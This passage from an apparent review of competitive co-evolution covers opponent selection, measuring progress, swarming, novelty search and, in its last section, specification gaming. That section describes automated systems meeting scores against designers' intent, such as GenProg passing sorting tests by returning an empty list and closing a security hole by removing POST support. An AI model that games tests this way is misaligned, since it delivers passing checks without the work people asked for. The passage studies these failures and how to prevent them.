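Selection alone favours only local progress. A hall of fame adds historical progress, but Miconi argues that no method can impose global progress as directly, because the designer would have to know opponents that nobody has seen. Miconi also cites a proof by the computer scientist Sevan Ficici that historical progress can lead away from the best overall strategy when strategies are judged by their average score. For example, a robot that beats nine of ten known opponents may beat only 30% of all possible opponents, while a robot that beats eight of the ten may beat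 70%.

Researchers measure local progress with opponents from the most recent generations, and historical progress with CIAO plots or a Master Tournament. They can only estimate global progress, and the best available opponents for this are champions from separate runs. When Miconi and Channon tested their simulated creatures this way, several champions with the same perfect record in their own run performed very differently against champions from other runs. Opponents from later generations of the same run give a weaker indication because, although the robot has never met them, they descend from opponents that its own population faced.

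Another option is to test against a fixed panel of opponents. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) describes a population of language-model agents whose scores against one another determine which survive. Their progress is measured against a separate panel that is chosen at the start and never undergoes selection. This makes scores from different generations comparable, although testing against weak opponents would give little information about how the agents would do against strong ones.

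### The Generalist algorithm

The selection method that Simione and Nolfi proposed in 2019, the Generalist algorithm, holds most opponents back while a few robots evolve, and then uses them to decide which robots to keep. Each population has 80 members, and one side stays fixed while the other evolves. When the predators are evolving, a phase goes like this:

1. The computer compares the scores of all the prey against all the predators. It sorts the prey into ten groups of eight, so that the prey in a group are vulnerable to much the same predators, and takes the best one from each group.
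2. For each of these ten prey, it picks the predator that does best against it.
3. The ten predators evolve against the ten prey for 100 generations. In each generation, every predator has one offspring, a copy in which random values replace 2% of the genes. The offspring takes its parent's place if it scores at least as well.
4. The computer tests the ten evolved predators against all 80 prey, including the 70 that it held back.
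5. It ranks them together with the 80 original predators and keeps the best 80 of the 90.

After five phases, the two sides swap roles. The ranking gives a predator more credit for catching a prey robot that usually escapes.

Suppose, leaving those weights aside, that a predator begins with an average score of 0.30 against all the prey. After 100 generations it scores 0.50 against the ten prey it evolved against, but only 0.25 against the other 70. Its new average is

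(10 × 0.50 + 70 × 0.25)/80 = 0.28

so it now ranks below its own ancestor. Simione and Nolfi call such changes opportunistic, and the ranking is meant to filter them out. It is a fairly mild filter. Only the worst ten of the 90 drop out in each phase, and a predator can become slightly worse against the held-back prey and still move up. Its average rises as long as the loss against those 70 is less than a seventh of the gain against the other ten.

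Machine learning researchers use a validation set for a similar purpose. They train a model on one part of their data and regularly test it on another. If its results keep improving on the training data but get worse on the validation data, the model is overfitting, or adapting to peculiarities of the training examples. The researchers can then stop training or go back to an earlier version.

Unlike the usual fixed validation set, the held-back prey evolve when their turn comes and may be among the ten training opponents in the next phase. The ranking also decides which predators survive, so over many phases the predators adapt to the whole prey population. Repeated use of a validation set causes the same problem in machine learning, so researchers keep a separate test set for the final assessment. In co-evolution, opponents from other runs can serve as the test set.

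Simione and Nolfi acknowledge that success against a limited number of held-back opponents does not guarantee global progress. They still expect it to help, because the number of strategies that work falls steeply as the number of different opponents grows, so a strategy that works against many is likely to be general.

### Progress over 150,000 generations

Simione and Nolfi tested the algorithm on simulated marXbots, round robots 17 cm across, in a walled arena 3 m by 3 m. The robots had infrared sensors all around their bodies and cameras that covered every direction. Prey had a slightly higher top speed than predators, but any robot became slower if it had driven fast during the previous 20 seconds. A trial lasted up to 100 seconds, and the scores depended on how long it took the predator and prey to touch, as in the Khepera experiments.

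The researchers compared the full algorithm with two controls. The "Simplified" version picked the ten opponents with the highest average scores, whether or not they differed from one another, and ranked the robots by their plain averages. In the "Vanilla" version, all 80 robots evolved against all 80 opponents, so there were none to hold back. Each version had five runs. The table shows the last generation for which the researchers found significant progress, with predators first and prey second:

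| | Full algorithm | Simplified | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical progress | 130,000 / 140,000 | 140,000 / 140,000 | none |
| Global progress | 80,000 / 120,000 | 90,000 / 110,000 | none |
| Increase in complexity of behaviour | 90,000 / 90,000 | 110,000 / 110,000 | none |

The figures for global progress come from tests against the final generation of the same runs, which are weaker evidence. The researchers therefore also matched the final robots of the full algorithm against those of the controls. The full algorithm's predators scored higher against prey from either control than against prey from their own condition, so the controls' prey were easier to catch. Its prey also did better against the controls' predators. The full algorithm had thus produced better predators and better prey, although the Simplified version had kept improving for about as long, but more slowly.

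The predators' average score during evolution fell over the generations even though the predators were improving. At generation 150,000 they scored about 0.25 against prey of their own time, but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000.

Simione and Nolfi attribute the failure of the Vanilla version to the missing filter. This is plausible, but the Vanilla version also differed in other ways. It scored robots against 80 opponents in every generation instead of ten, which should make specialisation harder, and it evolved the whole population at once. A closer control would evolve ten robots against ten opponents and then keep them without testing them against the rest.

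In another experiment, the researchers placed a cylinder 10 cm across and tall enough to hide a robot in the middle of the arena, and gave predators and prey the same top speed. The full and Simplified algorithms again produced lasting progress, at a similar rate, and the Vanilla version did not. Richer surroundings had slightly helped the Khepera robots, but here progress depended on the selection method.

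### More complex behaviour

The fitness function did not mention complexity, but the robots' movements became more varied as their performance improved. To measure this, Simione and Nolfi calculated how much a robot's commands to its wheels changed from one step to the next:

c = Σ (|change in forward speed| + |change in turning speed|) / (2 × number of steps)

A robot that drives in a steady circle scores close to zero, and one that often brakes, turns and reverses scores high. In some of the most complex trials, the predator suddenly reversed to block the prey robot each time the prey tried another way out.

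Across the generations of the full algorithm, complexity and performance had a correlation of 0.90 for predators and 0.95 for prey, but in the Vanilla runs there was practically none. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that both rise over time are strongly correlated. A robot that merely twitched would also score high on the complexity measure. Better evidence is that the full algorithm produced both the most successful robots and the most complex behaviour at the end. Simione and Nolfi note that some improvements left the behaviour no more complex, or even made it simpler.

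### Four methods compared

In 2025, Stefano Nolfi and Paolo Pagliuca published a larger comparison, *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*. They ran each of four methods ten times:

| Method | Opponents that a robot evolves against |
|---|---|
| Archive | ten drawn at random from all past champions, as in a hall of fame |
| Maxsolve* | ten drawn from an archive of at most 25,000 past champions, from which the computer removes inferior ones |
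| Archive* | ten drawn from the past champions of ten populations that evolve side by side |
| Generalist | ten from the current population of 80, with the other 70 held back |

Every run lasted 75 billion simulation steps, equivalent to almost 240 years of driving at ten steps per second. This total included the steps that the Generalist algorithm used to test robots against the full population, so the extra tests gave it no additional computing time.

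The robots were again simulated marXbots, but their controllers were larger. Each controller was a recurrent network with 25 long short-term memory units, which can store information over many steps. The method for changing the controllers was also new. In each generation, the computer made 40 slightly altered copies of a parent and scored them all. It then used all 40 scores to estimate which changes raised fitness and adjusted the parent in that direction, rather than keeping the best copy.

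The prey's wheels could turn at up to 10 radians per second and the predators' at up to 8.5. Nolfi and Pagliuca chose this ratio to balance the contest, so that neither side would reach the highest or lowest possible score. They had to make the two tasks about equally difficult, even though they did not have to describe any tactics.

All four methods led to historical progress and to some global progress in the long run. With the three archive methods, however, the robots sometimes got worse for a while. The researchers divided the runs into ten phases, and only the Generalist algorithm produced steady improvement in all of them.

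Nolfi and Pagliuca then picked a champion predator and a champion prey robot from the last 40 generations of each run and matched all 40 predators against all 40 prey. On the usual time-to-contact scores, where 1 is the best possible result for either side, the averages were:

| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
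| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Since every predator faced the same 40 prey and every prey robot the same 40 predators, the averages in each column are comparable. The Generalist champions were significantly better than all the others, as both predators and prey, and the Archive* champions were better than the Archive ones. The difference between Maxsolve* and Archive could be due to chance. Two of the Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 champion prey from the other methods, and two of the Generalist prey did equally well against the other methods' predators.

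The advantage of Archive* over Archive suggests that the variety of past opponents matters as well as their number. Robots from ten separate populations are less likely to share a weakness than successive champions of a single lineage.

Some of the champions could drive both forwards and backwards, and switched direction as the situation required. This ability was more common among the Generalist robots. A two-wheeled robot that can only drive forwards has to turn round to escape in the opposite direction, which delays its escape when an opponent is close. The researchers report this ability from watching the robots and do not say how many had it.

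### The weaknesses that remained

Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the same method did very well in some pairings and very badly in others. The strong predator that spun on the spot when a prey robot moved back and forth in front of it was a Generalist champion. Another champion prey robot circled a predator anticlockwise and drew the same easily avoided attack every time.

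The predator that spun and the prey that made it spin came from different runs, so the prey had evolved its back-and-forth movement against other predators. The movement happened to work on this one too.

Selection on average scores does little to remove such a weakness. Suppose one predator scores 0.60 against 79 prey and 0 against the last one, while another scores 0.59 against all 80. Their averages are 0.5925 and 0.59, so the predator with the weakness ranks higher. If the successful prey robot then has many offspring, the weakness lowers the predator's average further and selection can act on it. If a designer takes the predator out of the experiment before that happens, it will still have the weakness.

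The sample may also contain no opponent that exposes the problem. If one in 100 possible prey can defeat a certain predator completely, the chance of including none of them is 90% for a random sample of ten and 45% for a random sample of 80. A population of 80 related robots is a poorer sample than 80 prey picked independently. An opponent that evolves against one predator, as in the 1998 tests against fixed champions, is far more likely to find that predator's weakness than a randomly chosen opponent is.

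Using new random opponents every time would not solve this. Simione and Nolfi point out that such opponents never improve, so the robots never learn to beat strong ones. They cite a study of the board game Othello in which this method did much worse than a version of Maxsolve.

How the designer picks the sample therefore matters. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of picking opponents in Pong, a cat-and-mouse game and a game with several pursuers and evaders. An earlier method had picked opponents that behaved differently from one another. One of the new methods holds a tournament and picks opponents that produce different rankings of the other side's players. Two mice that run along quite different paths pose much the same challenge if the same cats catch both. Choosing by tournament results led to better and more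 varied players, but it required many additional contests.

### Programs evolved with language models

The recent paper *Digital Red Queen* studies the same problem using Core War programs that a language model writes and modifies. The model first evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. For 96.3% of the human programs, at least one evolved program won or tied. A single evolved program, however, beat or tied with only 27.9% of them on average, so the specialists were weak players individually.

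The researchers then did 96 runs in which each new program had to defeat earlier champions of its own run. They tested the evolved programs against 317 programs written by people, and the share that the evolved programs beat or tied grew from round to round. When each program faced up to ten earlier champions instead of just the latest one, 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles appeared among the programs.

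Even the programs that faced only the latest champion became more general, unlike the robots of the Vanilla version. This may be because every round of the search started from all the earlier champions, so old solutions remained available whichever opponents the researchers used. Programs from different runs also began to perform more alike against the human programs, although their code did not become more similar. This tendency was weak and appeared only across many runs.

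*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested evolved programs against both familiar and unfamiliar opponents. A language model rewrote programs that played capture-the-flag between two teams of three simulated boats. An existing method, which kept the same opponents throughout, produced programs that won 78% of their games against five familiar opponents but only 34% against five new ones. The researchers' method added each new champion to the set of opponents, and its programs won about 74% and 62%. Testing only against familiar opponents would have slightly favoured the existing method.

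The added champions may not account for the whole improvement. The new method also tested promising programs in more games, gave extra weight to the most difficult opponent, and used more computing time. The number of games was important in itself, because in early trials a program's score from three games per opponent barely predicted its score from 20 to 40 games.

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) reports a similar failure in two neural networks that learned by reward instead of evolving. The networks competed to paint the squares of a grid, and each kept winning about half its games against the other. But between 8,000 and 12,000 games of training, one network's win rate against a player that moved at random fell from 73.5% to 21.6%. Two random players would each win about half the time, so the network had become worse than random play.

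Singh then replaced the opponent with the random player in a fifth of the training games, and the win rate against the random player averaged 77.1% over ten runs. This remedy is easy to apply, but the networks were tested against the same random player they had trained against, so the result does not show how well they would do against an unfamiliar opponent.

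## Selecting for survival alone, or for novelty

Better opponents make a score more informative, but the designer still has to write it. Another approach is to specify less about what the robots should do. Researchers have scored prey only on staying alive, let robots reproduce whenever they had gathered enough energy, or selected robots only for behaving differently from earlier ones. This work took place in simulation, except for one experiment with seven small robots, in which only two numbers per prey robot evolved.

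### Prey that evolved to swarm

Biologists have suggested many reasons why animals swarm. One is that a crowd of moving prey confuses a predator, which then finds it hard to single out a target. Olson, Hintze and colleagues (2012), in *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior*, tested in simulation whether confusion alone could make swarming evolve. One predator hunted 50 prey in a closed arena for 2,000 time steps. It moved three times as fast as the prey but turned more slowly. If A<sub>t</sub> is the number of prey alive at step t, the scores were

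F<sub>prey</sub> = Σ A<sub>t</sub>

F<sub>predator</sub> = Σ (50 − A<sub>t</sub>)

summed over all 2,000 steps. The two always add up to 100,000. A prey that survives for 500 steps adds about 500 to the prey's score, and its death then adds about 1,500 to the predator's. Neither score depends on how close together the prey stay.

Confusion was a separate rule. The predator automatically attacked prey that it could see within 5 units, at most once every ten steps, and succeeded with probability

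P = 1/n

where n is the number of prey, including the target, that it could see within 30 units of the target. A lone target never escaped. If the target had four visible neighbours, the predator needed five attacks on average, which took about 50 steps. In the control runs, neighbours made no difference to the predator's chances.

The researchers ran each condition 180 times for 1,200 generations, with these average results:

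| | With confusion | Without confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Other prey within 30 units | 12.5 | 0.7 |
| Distance to the nearest other prey | 22.5 | 46.7 |
| Prey alive at the end, out of 50 | 34.7 | 25.5 |

The prey formed swarms in 70% of the runs where the predator could be confused, but never in the runs where it couldn't, when they spread out as far as possible. The predators differed between these runs as well as the prey, so swarming may not explain the whole gap in survival. A predator that can be confused would miss some scattered prey too, because even they sometimes have a neighbour nearby.

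The evolved controllers were simple. By the last generation, the prey ignored the predator and reacted only to each other, for example by following the one in front or circling the nearest. The predator used only the two central segments of its field of view. It turned in one direction until a prey appeared there, then drove at it. As a result, it mostly attacked prey at the edge of a swarm, where there were fewer neighbours to reduce its chances of a catch.

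Swarming was emergent, since neither score measures it. But the rule P = 1/n makes a crowd safer by definition, and in control runs without that rule, the same two scores produced scattered prey. The experiment therefore shows that confusion is enough for swarming to evolve, but not that selection for survival generally leads to it. The researchers also gave all 50 prey the same genotype and a joint score to exclude competition between individuals, so a behaviour that got some prey killed could spread if it saved a larger number of others.

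The confusion rule counts only the neighbours that the predator can see, so a narrow view protects it from confusion. When Olson and colleagues set the predator's angle of view by hand, the prey evolved to swarm at 120 degrees but not at 60 degrees or less. Olson, Hintze and colleagues later let the angle evolve in *Exploring the coevolution of predator and prey morphology and behavior* (2016), a simulation with 30 runs of 25,000 generations each. They expected a narrow view to end swarming. Predators did evolve a narrower view when the prey swarmed, and the prey then scattered. But a wide view finds scattered prey sooner, so the predators' view widened again and the prey went back to swarming. In one-to-one chases, a forward-looking view had evolved without any crowd to cause confusion, so confusion is at most one reason why such a view evolves.

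Not all real predators follow the 1/n rule. A review that Olson and colleagues cite found signs of confusion in 16 of 25 predator-prey systems, and *Raptors avoid the confusion effect by targeting fixed points* calls the evidence "far from universal". Some hawks steer towards a fixed point in a swarm of bats and seize whichever bat they run into. *Coevolutionary attack and avoidance strategies in predators and grouping prey* reports that these hawks are as successful inside the swarm as outside it.

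How a predator chooses its target affects whether prey evolve to group together, even without predator confusion. Olson, Knoester and Adami (2013), in *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack*, simulated the "selfish herd", in which each animal tries to keep others between itself and the predator. Some of their simulations had no predator, and the computer removed prey at intervals, for example from the edge of the group. They found that the method of attack was critical to whether herding evolved. *A Balanced Mixture of Antagonistic Pressures Promotes the Evolution of Parallel Movement* reports the same pattern in another simulation. Prey bunched together when predators attacked the nearest prey or those at the edge, and scattered when predators attacked the centre or the densest area. Scoring prey on survival alone therefore does not determine whether they will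 group or scatter.

### Eight predators with one sensor each

Scoring only the outcome can also produce teamwork. Georgiev, Tanev and Shimohara (2019), in *Coevolution of the Asymmetric Morphology and the Behaviour of Simple Predator Agents*, simulated eight identical predators, each with two wheels and a single sensor. The sensor pointed along one line and detected only whether a predator, the prey, both or neither was on it. A controller therefore consisted of eight wheel speeds, two for each of the four possible readings. The prey did not evolve. It ran directly away from the nearest predator at the predators' top speed, so a single predator could not catch it by following.

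The table shows the controller that performed best when the researchers added errors to the sensor readings. Speeds are percentages of the maximum, and negative values mean reverse.

| The sensor detects | Left wheel | Right wheel | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 30 | 100 | circles to the left |
| a predator | −75 | −70 | backs away |
| the prey | 100 | 95 | drives forward, bearing slightly right |
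| both | 100 | 100 | drives straight ahead |

The predators start in a cluster to one side of the prey. Those that detect another predator back away, so the group spreads out. Eventually one detects the prey and chases it. This controller's sensor points 20 degrees left of straight ahead, so when the predator loses the prey, the prey is almost always to its left, and the predator finds it again by circling left. The chase therefore follows an anticlockwise curve, which drives the prey towards the other predators. A predator approaching from the opposite side detects both the prey and its pursuer and heads straight at them.

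Georgiev and colleagues observed that some predators kept moving away during the hunt, and suggested that the team had emergent knowledge that it did not need all eight predators. A simpler explanation, based on the table, is that a predator backs away whenever it detects only another predator, whatever is happening to the prey.

Under the same scoring rule, the predators' success depended heavily on the angle of the sensor. With the sensor fixed straight ahead, they caught the prey from about four of ten starting positions on average, and from six in the best of 32 runs. When the angle could evolve between 2 and 40 degrees to the left, they caught it from all ten, on average by the tenth generation.

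That rule contained some guidance. For each starting position, lower scores were better:

prey caught: the time taken

prey not caught: 10,000 + the closest distance that any predator reached

Closeness to the prey only ranked the failed attempts, as in Duarte and colleagues' rule for leaving a room. The team shared one score, so a predator lost no points by driving the prey towards a teammate instead of catching it itself.

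### Worlds without a written fitness function

Some simulations do not rank individuals. Individuals reproduce if they gather enough energy and die if they run out. These simulations lie beyond even the implicit end of Floreano and Urzelai's fitness space, because they have no fitness formula whose terms could be counted.

In *Emergent adaptive behaviour of GRN-controlled simulated robots in a changing environment*, Yao, Storme and colleagues (2016) placed simulated robots on a 90-by-90 grid with scattered food. The robots' controllers imitated gene regulatory networks, in which genes switch one another on and off, so that different parts of the genotype are active in different conditions. The robots could move, reproduce, attack, defend themselves or join together, and each action used energy. Food grew back, but the robots needed extra energy in the harsher seasons.

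The researchers ran 50 simulations with these robots and 50 with robots controlled by neural networks. In many of the gene-network runs, the robots preyed on each other more as food ran out. The neural-network robots attacked more often overall, but not specifically when food was scarce. The gene-network populations also lasted longer. On average, they died out when about 78 food sources remained, compared with about 120 for the neural-network populations.

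Yao and colleagues interpret the increase in preying as an adaptation to scarcity. The comparison with the other robots supports this, but food usually declined during a run, so scarcity increased along with the time available for evolution. The robots also crowded together when food was scarce, giving them more chances to attack. In one run, the researchers restored the food after preying had become common, and the robots continued to prey on each other. This suggests that the change was inherited and no longer depended on scarcity.

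Evolution shaped when the robots attacked, but the designers had built in the attack itself, what a robot lost by attacking and the energy it could gain. The controllers also contained a measure of success, because active parts of the network persisted or faded partly according to their effect on the robot's energy. Although there was no formula for choosing parents, the designers had still decided what counted as doing well.

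Individual energy was also an unreliable guide to the survival of the population. Selection favoured robots that obtained energy, but Yao and colleagues point out that robots that gather food very efficiently may eat it faster than it grows back, and then all starve. In most of the runs they show, the population collapsed shortly after preying increased.

### Predators that evolved from prey

Avida is a software system in which small computer programs occupy a grid, copy themselves and mutate. In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013) added an attack instruction that could enter a program through mutation. Each run began with nine identical prey that moved at random and tried to eat and reproduce. A program became a predator when it made a kill. In 30 runs, predators and prey evolved in the same world for about 19,500 prey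 generations. In another 30 runs, the prey evolved without predators.

Both predators and prey improved. Predators from the middle of a run had the most success against the earliest prey and the least against the latest. Later predators also attacked prey from the middle of the run more successfully than earlier predators did. This is historical progress because all the opponents came from the same run.

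The prey improved partly by using more sensory information, but for long periods they became harder to catch while their use of it hardly changed. Wagner and colleagues call this a "strategy chase", in which a population moves between behaviours of similar complexity. It resembles the strategy changes among the Khepera robots, except that these prey kept getting better at avoiding predators.

By the end, prey that had evolved with predators based 9.4% of their actions on sensory information, compared with 5.0% for prey that had evolved alone. Adding obstacles to the world had no detectable effect on this figure. Evolving with predators also made the prey better at finding food. When the researchers put both kinds of prey in a world without predators, the descendants of those that had evolved with predators usually became the majority. Such a population typically won 23 or 24 of its 30 contests.

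Wagner and colleagues think the prey reused parts of a strategy for detecting and fleeing predators to detect and fetch food. To test how much the prey relied on their senses, the researchers made food invisible to them. Fitness, measured as food eaten per unit of time needed to reproduce, fell by about 10% in prey that had evolved with predators and hardly changed in the others.

No formula ranked the predators, but the energy rules determined how hard it was to live as one. A program needed ten units of food to reproduce, and a predator received only a tenth of what its victim had eaten. A predator whose victims had each eaten ten units therefore had to kill ten of them for each offspring. If it had received the full amount, one kill would have been enough, and a much clumsier hunter could have reproduced.

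Wagner and colleagues also protected the prey from extinction by making every attack fail when fewer than 700 prey were left. They did this to keep prey numbers comparable between runs, but it also prevented predators from eating all their prey and then starving, a safeguard that predators in nature don't have.

### How much an energy rule can give away

An energy rule can favour a behaviour so strongly that its evolution is no surprise. Demšar and Lebar Bajec (2017), in *Evolution of Collective Behaviour in an Artificial World*, call this "steered evolution" and tried to avoid it in a simulation of grouping. Each of the 100 prey began with 1,000 units of energy, gained one per time step, and lost ten for colliding with another prey or straying outside a large living area. When a prey died, the computer chose two living ones as parents for its replacement, favouring those with more energy.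 Energy was therefore the fitness function, and it included no term for grouping.

The predators in this simulation had fixed, hand-written behaviour. Demšar and Lebar Bajec made them impossible to confuse, because confusion combined with attacks on isolated prey would have pushed the prey into groups. The predators also chose at random among four ways of attacking. Attacks on the nearest or most isolated prey should favour grouping, while attacks on the centre or on dense areas should work against it. The model still produced three kinds of group behaviour known from fish: loose swarming, circling round a common centre and swimming in parallel. Because the rules also punished crowding, this is better evidence that prey can discover grouping than a swarm that evolves under the 1/n rule. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty for straying may still have helped by keeping the prey in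 the same area, although they made that area large to limit the effect.

The experiment with physical robots steered evolution much more strongly. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Translating Virtual Prey-Predator Interaction to Real-World Robotic Environments*, used six prey robots and one predator robot, after more extensive tests in simulation. Prey robots gathered when their cameras detected the colour of other prey, and fled when they detected the predator's "odour", which the system displayed as light around the predator. Evolution could change only two thresholds, which determined how readily a robot gathered and how readily it fled.

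A prey robot regained energy after stopping beside a companion and used energy when fleeing, so the designers had written the benefit of gathering directly into the rules. A prey robot that "died" stayed in the arena and received new thresholds from a computer. The simulated predator steered towards groups of prey, but communication delays prevented the physical one from doing so, and it drove at random instead. The experiment shows that such an energy system can run on real robots, but it gave evolution little room for strategies the designers had not foreseen.

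### Selecting for difference

Novelty search selects robots for behaving unlike the robots before them, whether or not they come closer to the goal. Its inventors, Lehman and Stanley, argue in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that a fitness function often fails to reward the intermediate steps that lead to a solution.

The designer first chooses some measures of behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends up. Each robot then becomes a point in a space with one dimension per measure. The novelty of a robot x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in that space:

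ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ<sub>i</sub>), for i = 1 to k

Here μ<sub>i</sub> is the i-th nearest neighbour. The computer looks for neighbours in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots that were novel when they first appeared.

Suppose a designer describes predators by their average speed and their average distance from the nearest wall, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first three predators were all chasers, at (0.9, 0.5), (0.9, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.5). If novelty is the mean distance to the two nearest earlier predators (k = 2), a fourth chaser at (0.8, 0.6) has a novelty of 0.10. A predator that creeps along a wall, at (0.1, 0.1), has a novelty of 0.85, even if it never catches anything. Once several predators have crept along walls, that behaviour is no longer novel, and selection favours something else.

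Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. The ordinary fitness function rewarded robots for ending up close to the goal, and therefore also for getting stuck in dead ends next to it. Novelty search rewarded them for ending up where few others had. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs, compared with three for the fitness function and four for random selection. In the easier maze, novelty search and the fitness function always succeeded, but novelty search needed a third as many trials.

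They also evolved a simulated two-legged robot and measured its behaviour by its position at each second of the trial. At first, robots could score well just by falling over in a new way. Novelty search eventually produced robots that walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres when selection rewarded distance. The best one walked 13.7 metres, twice as far as the best robot selected for distance.

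These results depended on the robots' surroundings. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could wander into empty space, where every new stopping place counted as novel. Only five of 100 runs then solved the maze with novelty search, and two did with the fitness function. The walls had limited the ways a robot could be different, and getting through the maze was one of the few that remained.

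The choice of measures mattered too. Lehman and Stanley state that the measures "must be fitted to the domain", as a fitness function must. A robot's final position is a suitable measure when the task is to reach a position. When they measured only the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs in the enclosed maze. Two robots at the same distance then counted as identical, even if one was in a dead end and the other on the right path. Extra detail did much less harm, and recording the position 200 times per trial made no significant difference.

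### Novelty with an opponent

In a predator and prey experiment, a population selected only for new behaviour may become too weak to challenge the other side. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) studied this problem in simulation in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*. Both robots had the same top speed, and a trial lasted up to 100 seconds. A robot's fitness score was the share of trials it won against past champions. The researchers measured novelty by trial length, average speed, and average distance from the opponent and from the nearest wall.

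They ran five forms of selection 30 times each and tested the best robots against champions from all of them. The table gives the average share of these contests that the best robots won, and a measure of how evenly the runs covered the possible behaviours:

| Selection | Wins, predators | Wins, prey | Coverage, predators | Coverage, prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fitness on both sides | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
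| novelty on both sides | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| novelty for predators only | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| novelty for prey only | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| novelty with a minimum fitness | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Novelty search clearly produced more varied behaviour, but it did not produce significantly better robots than selection on fitness. Selecting both predators and prey for novelty gave the worst prey and, by a small margin, the worst predators. A population selected for novelty did better against opponents selected for winning, which left it less room for new but useless behaviour. But varied opponents did not significantly improve a population selected on fitness.

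The last method in the table brought back the fitness function as a filter. Robots below the median fitness of their population scored zero, and the others competed on novelty alone. This produced much more variety than selection on fitness, with results about as good. But the designers again had to define success and decide how much of it to require. A more lenient threshold and a stricter one both worked less well.

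The extra variety included useful strategies. Under selection on fitness, predators in 23 of the 30 runs converged on chasing the prey at full speed. The novelty methods also found predators that drove to a wall, stopped there facing the centre and rushed at passing prey. Others turned on the spot to keep facing the prey and attacked when it came near. These ambushers were about as successful as the chasers, but only one of the fitness runs explored similar behaviour.

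Floreano and colleagues' predators had evolved to wait at a wall without any reward for novelty, but their prey were too fast to catch by simply chasing them. When predator and prey were equally fast, chasing worked well enough that there was little selection pressure to replace it. Novelty search is most useful in a case like this, where a good strategy is already common and others are just as good.

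Novelty search could reward the ambushers because Gomes and colleagues measured speed and distance from the wall, which distinguished ambushers from chasers. They had chosen these measures because they seemed relevant to the task. If the researchers had recorded only trial length, a predator that waited 30 seconds at a wall for its prey would have counted as identical to one that caught its prey after a 30-second chase.

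## Scores met against the designers' intention

Predators that waited at a wall surprised and pleased the researchers who evolved them. Other designers have got high scores from robots or programs that did not do what they wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprises, welcome and unwelcome, from researchers who evolve programs, circuits and robots.

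The way to prevent specification gaming depends on its cause. The score may be a poor substitute for the goal, the simulator may contain an error, or the test may have a feature that nobody noticed. Sometimes nothing is wrong, and evolution has produced a valid solution that the designer had not imagined.

### Scores that are poor substitutes for the goal

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved both the bodies and the controllers of simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. He wanted them to move over land with limbs or snake-like motions, and scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over. Some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

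A simple calculation shows why height paid off. Suppose a uniform pole of height h tips over without its foot slipping. Its centre moves h/2 sideways, so its average speed over ten seconds is

v = (h/2)/10 = h/20

A pole 2 m tall scores 0.1 m per second and a pole 10 m tall scores 0.5, and neither needs a controller. Any mutation that lengthens the body immediately raises the score. Walking scores little until several joints move in a coordinated way.

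Sims kept speed as the score but changed the start of the trial. The simulator first let each creature collapse, without friction or muscle force, until its centre of mass stopped sinking. It then began to measure speed, so a tall creature no longer gained an advantage by falling over.

Peter Krcah later evolved creatures to jump, using a different simulator. His first score was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. It produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower that did not move. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start. Some of the new creatures were very tall and appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. When he watched them, he saw that they were made of a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, and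 the foot swung up into the air.

The following table compares three ways of scoring a jump. The figures, in centimetres, are invented but roughly match Krcah's description:

| Creature | Highest centre of gravity | Block that started lowest | Whichever part is lowest at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm tall, jumps 7 cm | 14.5 | 7 | 7 |
| tower 100 cm tall, motionless | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| pole 100 cm tall, falls head first | 90 | 65 | 2 |

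Krcah's second score solved the tower problem but not the pole problem. The score in the last column would have ranked all three correctly, because the pole's head is close to the ground when its foot is in the air. Sims had scored jumping by the height of a creature's lowest part, which avoids the problem if the computer recalculates at each moment which part is lowest.

A set of tests can have the same weakness as a formula. GenProg is a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, and its fitness function is based on the tests that the changed program passes. Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, describes how he and others tried it out. MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order:

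a<sub>1</sub> ≤ a<sub>2</sub> ≤ … ≤ a<sub>n</sub>

The "repaired" sorting program always returned an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the program passed the tests, which did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. Checking only the length of the list would not have been enough, since a program could then return five zeros for any five numbers. According to Weimer, adding tests led to a better repair.

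Another program was a small web server with a security hole in the part that handles POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. The researchers supplied five tests of normal use, such as fetching the home page, and one that exposed the hole. GenProg closed the hole by removing support for POST requests, which none of the five tests used. When the researchers added a test that did, GenProg produced a good repair.

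Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* that this problem is general. Tests cover only part of what a program should do, so a program can always pass them all and still fail to do the rest. Weimer suggested that researchers check their tests by asking whether a program that is empty, runs forever or always crashes could pass them.

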